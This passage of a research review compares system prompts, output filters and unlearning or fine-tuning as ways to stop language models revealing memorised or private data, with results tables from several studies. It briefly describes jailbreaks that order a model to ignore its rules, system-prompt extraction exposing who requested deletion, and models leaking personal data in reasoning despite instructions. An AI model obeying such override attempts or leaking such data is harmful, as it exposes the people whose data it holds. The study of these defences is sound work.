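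They also point out that removing data from the new weights cannot take it back from outsiders who already have a copy of the old ones. Unlearning therefore matters mainly when outsiders have only had access through an interface, and in that case suppression may be enough. This argument does not cover a hospital that has kept its model private and now wants to publish a cleaned version.

Thaker and colleagues also assume an "honest but curious" user, who asks ordinary questions and does not try to get round the defence. Their tests therefore leave out the adversarial requests most likely to defeat an instruction. The researchers accept that prompts may be more vulnerable to jailbreaks than unlearning is, though neither is secure. They suggest using a prompt as a temporary measure until the deployer can fine-tune the model.

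Prompting had one clear advantage in these experiments. The prompted models usually refused questions about the forbidden topic, while the fine-tuned ones were more likely to make up an answer. An invented diagnosis attached to a real patient's name could do harm in a hospital, even though it reveals nothing true.

### Deletion requests that keep arriving

Patients would ask for deletion at different times, so the model would need repeated rounds of unlearning. Each round takes computing time and can damage the model or undo earlier rounds. *ICCU* (Pan and Wang, 2026) avoids this by storing rules outside the model.

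For each deletion request, the method groups the data by meaning and has a language model write a short rule describing each group. It then discards the original data and keeps the rules and each group's average position in an embedding, a numerical representation of meaning. Software measures how far each new question is from the nearest group. If the question is distant, the model answers normally. If it is close, the software retrieves the three nearest rules and either applies them through a separate filter or puts them in the system prompt. In the system-prompt version, the model judges whether the question matches a rule and also writes an answer as though there were no rules. If the question matches, the software replaces the answer with a refusal.

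The table shows Qwen3-14B's accuracy after three successive requests to forget the WMDP topics. Lower scores are better on those topics, where chance is about 25 percent, and higher scores are better on MMLU.

| Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6% | 57.9% | 59.1% | 74.7% |
| Gradient ascent | 25.5% | 27.8% | 23.7% | 23.9% |
| RMU | 46.1% | 42.5% | 39.9% | 59.9% |
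| O³, designed for repeated requests | 25.6% | 26.7% | 23.0% | 61.9% |
| ICCU, rules in the system prompt | 28.9% | 28.7% | 26.2% | 73.3% |

ICCU suppressed the topics almost as well as the strongest unlearning methods and damaged general ability far less. It also worked with many requests. Pan and Wang tested it by adding 20 requests, each covering five of the invented authors. The refusal rate for any earlier request varied by at most 2 percentage points as they added new rules, and the system wrongly refused 2 to 5 percent of questions about other authors.

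These results provide little evidence about instructions alone, because much of the effect comes from the distance check. In a test of the filter version, the distance check by itself refused at least 98 percent of the WMDP questions and 5.0 percent of the MMLU questions. Adding the rules lowered refusals to between 93 and 97 percent on WMDP and 3.1 percent on MMLU, so the rules mainly helped by preventing some needless refusals. When the model used the rules on every question, without the distance check, it refused 27.4 percent of the MMLU questions.

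The main test also favours ICCU because Pan and Wang wrote the rules from the same questions they tested, and set the distance limit so that at least 95 percent of those questions would fall inside it. Tests with reworded questions are more informative. The filter version refused at least 92 percent of questions about the forgotten authors after paraphrasing or translation into French, Portuguese or Russian, while a trained classifier caught as few as 11 percent in Russian. The filter also withstood two common jailbreaks, including one that ordered the model to ignore its rules. These tests show that the filter recognises forbidden questions, but the models had never learned about the authors, so the tests don't show whether it protects memorised data.

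The knowledge stays in the model's weights. In the system-prompt version, as in one of Xiao and colleagues' methods, the model writes the forbidden answer before software hides it. A rule precise enough to protect Marta Lindqvist may have to name her. An attacker who extracted the system prompt would then learn that she had asked the hospital to delete her records.

### Memorised news articles

Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*, compared a system prompt with unlearning on memorised text in general, not personal data. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on CNN articles, gave it the beginning of each article and measured how closely its continuation matched the original. They tried six system prompts, including some from commercial products, and reported results for the best one. They also tuned the settings of each unlearning method.

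The main measure is a win rate, the chance that a method produces less copying than another randomly chosen method on the same article and similarity measure. The table also includes scores for answering factual questions about the protected articles and other articles.

| Method | Win rate | Facts in protected articles | Facts in other articles | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6% | 40.5 | 40.6 | 35.3 |
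| System prompt | 54.1% | 33.4 | 33.0 | 34.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 30.3% | 26.9 | 25.8 | 27.9 |
| Gradient difference | 64.1% | 16.9 | 16.2 | 15.8 |
| KL minimisation | 61.4% | 16.9 | 15.9 | 17.6 |
| Preference optimisation | 66.2% | 28.3 | 24.7 | 33.1 |

The system prompt beat one unlearning method and lost to three, but all four damaged the model's factual knowledge more than the prompt did. The prompt's win rate of 54.1 percent is the share of comparisons it won, so it depends on which other methods were included and does not show how much copying the prompt prevented. A method can win a comparison by copying one word fewer. Some of the prompted model's answers still contained long copied passages.

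Part of the scoring would also need to be reversed for privacy. Copyright law protects the wording of an article but not the facts in it, so Wei and colleagues count it as a success when the model can still answer questions about a protected article. With a patient's record, that would be a failure, because the facts themselves are private. The system prompt lowered the factual score by only 18 percent on the protected articles, which suggests that a model can stop reciting a record and still reveal the facts in it. The prompt did not tell the model to hide facts, so one written for privacy might do better.

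An instruction reduced copying here but did nothing on TOFU, which is odd because both experiments used Llama 2 7B Chat. The training data may explain the difference. The TOFU model was trained to answer questions and then tested on the same questions, so withholding an answer went against its training. The news model was trained to reproduce articles, which may have preserved more of its original tendency to refuse requests. Choosing the best of six prompts would also have helped. If the training data is the reason, a hospital that fine-tunes on requests paired with finished letters should expect a result closer to TOFU's.

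Wei and colleagues also tested models that had not trained on the articles but could read them in the prompt. A system prompt raised the win rate from 25.4 to 59.1 percent for Llama 2 7B Chat and from 15.9 to 28.4 percent for Llama 2 70B Chat. It had almost no effect on the factual scores, so it did less harm to those scores when the articles were in the prompt than when the models had trained on them.

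### Personal data in a model's reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Personal data from the prompt can end up in these steps even if the final answer leaves it out, and companies often log the steps. *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts* (Das, Chintha and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked for a promotion announcement with no personal identifiers. The model wrote the employee's name, ID and email address in its reasoning while it worked out how to remove them. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (Ahrend, Eder and colleagues, 2026) reports that this leakage can occur even when the model has instructions not to restate personal data.

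Das and colleagues compared a long privacy prompt with fine-tuning on five open models. The privacy prompt listed types of personal data and told the model to replace each item with a placeholder before reasoning about it. The fine-tuning used 350 medical and financial examples whose reasoning avoided personal data. Some test questions could be answered without the personal data in their prompts, some required it, and others were designed to manipulate the model into revealing it.

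They measured leakage in two main ways. Software calculated the share of words or word fragments in the reasoning that repeated personal data from the prompt. GPT-4o mini gave each response a privacy score from 0 to 100, where 100 means no leakage.

| Model | Counted leakage, no defence | Long prompt | Training | Privacy score, no defence | Long prompt | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.00% | 5.80% | 0.06% | 93.1 | 98.6 | 96.9 |
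| Phi-4 | 12.11% | 2.50% | 1.30% | 84.6 | 99.0 | 90.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 8.21% | 4.06% | −2.57% | 77.6 | 97.1 | 81.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.04% | 1.26% | 0.81% | 66.5 | 79.9 | 91.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | 6.77% | 7.60% | 1.47% | 60.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |

Training did better for all five models by the count, but the long prompt did better for GPT-OSS-20B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B according to the judge. One of the counts must be wrong, because the paper reports that training reduced QwQ-32B's leakage by 10.78 percentage points from a baseline of 8.21%, which would leave a negative share.

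The two measures can disagree because the count is divided by the length of the reasoning. If a model repeats 10 pieces of personal data in 200 words, its rate is 5 percent. If a prompt makes it repeat 8 in 100 words, the rate rises to 8 percent even though the model has leaked less. A judge might give the shorter version a better score. The judge might also reward a model for announcing that it will protect someone's data, even if it repeats the data in the same sentence. Das and colleagues say the software behind the count may have missed some personal data and flagged text that was not personal, and that a person needs to check its results.

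The count also gives a first name the same weight as an insurance number. On a third measure, which gives more weight to sensitive items, training does better than prompting for every model except QwQ-32B. With the long prompt, Phi-4's unweighted count fell by almost 80 percent, but its weighted score rose slightly, from 0.0300 to 0.0313. The prompt may therefore have removed mostly the less sensitive items.

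The comparison does not isolate the effect of training either, because the fine-tuned models also had a short system prompt telling them never to reveal personal data in their reasoning or answers. Some of the apparent benefit of training could come from that prompt. Das and colleagues did not report results for the short prompt without training, or for training with the long prompt.

Das and colleagues conclude that prompting is enough for stronger models while weaker ones need training, and a later abstract of *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts* for the machine-learning conference ICML repeats this. The conclusion rests on the judge's scores for five models, and it requires counting Llama-3.3-70B, the largest of them, as one of the weaker ones. Neither approach made the models much less useful, since the same judge's utility scores all stayed above 95 out of 100. Manipulative questions caused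 the most leakage with or without a defence, and they too caused less after training than with the long prompt.

### Deciding what is appropriate to share

An assistant that writes emails has to share some personal data. *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (Lan, Inan and colleagues, 2025) uses this task to compare a prompt with training. Lan's dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), gives the details. The prompt tells the model to consider each personal detail before it answers and explain whether sharing it is necessary, helpful, optional or inappropriate.

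For the training, GPT-4 generated examples that mix details the task requires, $A$, with details the model should withhold, $D$. The model earns a reward

$$R = \frac{|A_{\text{present}}|}{|A|} - \frac{|D_{\text{present}}|}{|D|}$$

where "present" means that keywords for the detail appear in the answer. Suppose a restaurant booking requires a name, a date and the number of guests, and the model also knows the user's income and medical history. An email with only the three required details earns 1. Adding the medical history reduces the reward to 0.5, and refusing to write the email earns 0. The model therefore can't get a high reward by withholding everything. An answer without the reasoning section earns −1, so the training builds on the prompt's method instead of replacing it.

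The researchers trained on 590 examples and then tested the models on PrivacyLens, whose scenarios are longer and involve tools. The table shows the share of helpful answers that leaked sensitive data.

| Model | No defence | Prompt | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 52.1% | 46.6% | 29.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.4% | 45.7% | 33.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.9% | 31.5% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 51.2% | 44.4% | 34.4% |

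The prompt reduced leakage by 11 to 19 percent, and training reduced it by 24 to 43 percent. Mistral 7B's helpfulness also fell from 1.78 to 1.17 on a scale of 0 to 3 with the prompt, but was 1.84 after training. The other models' helpfulness changed by at most 0.24 points under either approach.

The prompt helped larger commercial models more. It reduced the same measure from 35.9 to 25.4 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 38.2 to 26.9 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both released in 2025. With only a prompt, these models leaked less than any of the small models after training. Choosing a better model can therefore matter more than choosing between a prompt and training. Training may not be an option for a closed model, a limit Cheng and colleagues acknowledge for their own method.

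A later paper, *It Takes Two* (2026), found a smaller benefit from the same training. Leakage in helpful answers fell from 49.4 to 43.2 percent for Qwen2.5 7B, about the same improvement Lan and colleagues got from the prompt alone. It fell from 35.0 to 32.4 percent for Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 44.8 to 46.6 percent for Olmo 3 7B. Differences in set-up could explain part of the gap between the papers. The new method in *It Takes Two*, which uses the model as its own teacher, lowered leakage to 36.7, 26.5 and 30.4 percent for the three models, respectively.

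Rewards based on forbidden keywords also miss indirect disclosures. If "diabetes" is on the list, a model can mention the patient's insulin injections without losing any reward. Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyAlign*, criticise this method for relying on lists that a language model wrote, with no human judgement of what is private. They collected 3,516 human assessments of 1,350 pairs of responses and used them to train small models, which did better on the team's own benchmark and on existing ones. Two annotators gave the same verdict on whether a response leaked sensitive information 78.4 percent of the time, so a difference of a few percentage points between a prompt and training may mean little.

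Tests with fixed scenarios may also understate the danger. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes work that turned such tests into live environments and found substantially higher risks when AI agents interacted.

The table compares the studies in this section that tested a run-time measure against training.

| Study | Where the data was | Was the prompt tested alone? | Attack | Effect | Utility cost |
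|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thaker and colleagues, invented authors | Weights | Yes | Ordinary questions | Instruction changed nothing; output filters refused 82.5–100% of questions about forgotten authors | Almost none for the best filters; the weakest blocked most harmless answers |
| Thaker and colleagues, Harry Potter | Weights | Yes | Ordinary questions | Instruction halved familiarity in Llama 2 7B; 20 steps of fine-tuning did better | Instruction cut HellaSwag accuracy from 57.7% to 18.9% |
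| Pan and Wang, Qwen3-14B | Weights | No, a distance check and software refusals were added | Multiple-choice questions on hazardous topics | Accuracy close to chance, as with the strongest unlearning | MMLU fell from 74.7% to 73.3%; with unlearning, to 61.9% or lower |
| Wei and colleagues, news articles | Weights | Yes | The beginning of each article | Win rate of 54.1% for the prompt and 30.3–66.2% for unlearning | Score on facts in other articles fell from 40.6 to 33.0 with the prompt and to 15.9–25.8 with unlearning |
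| Das and colleagues | Context | Yes, but the trained models also had a short prompt | Ordinary and manipulative questions | Count favoured training for all five models, with one impossible figure; judge favoured the prompt for three | Utility scores stayed above 95 out of 100 |
| Lan and colleagues | Context | Yes | Ordinary tasks for an assistant | Leakage in helpful answers fell by 11–19% with the prompt and 24–43% with training | Prompt made Mistral 7B much less helpful; little change otherwise |
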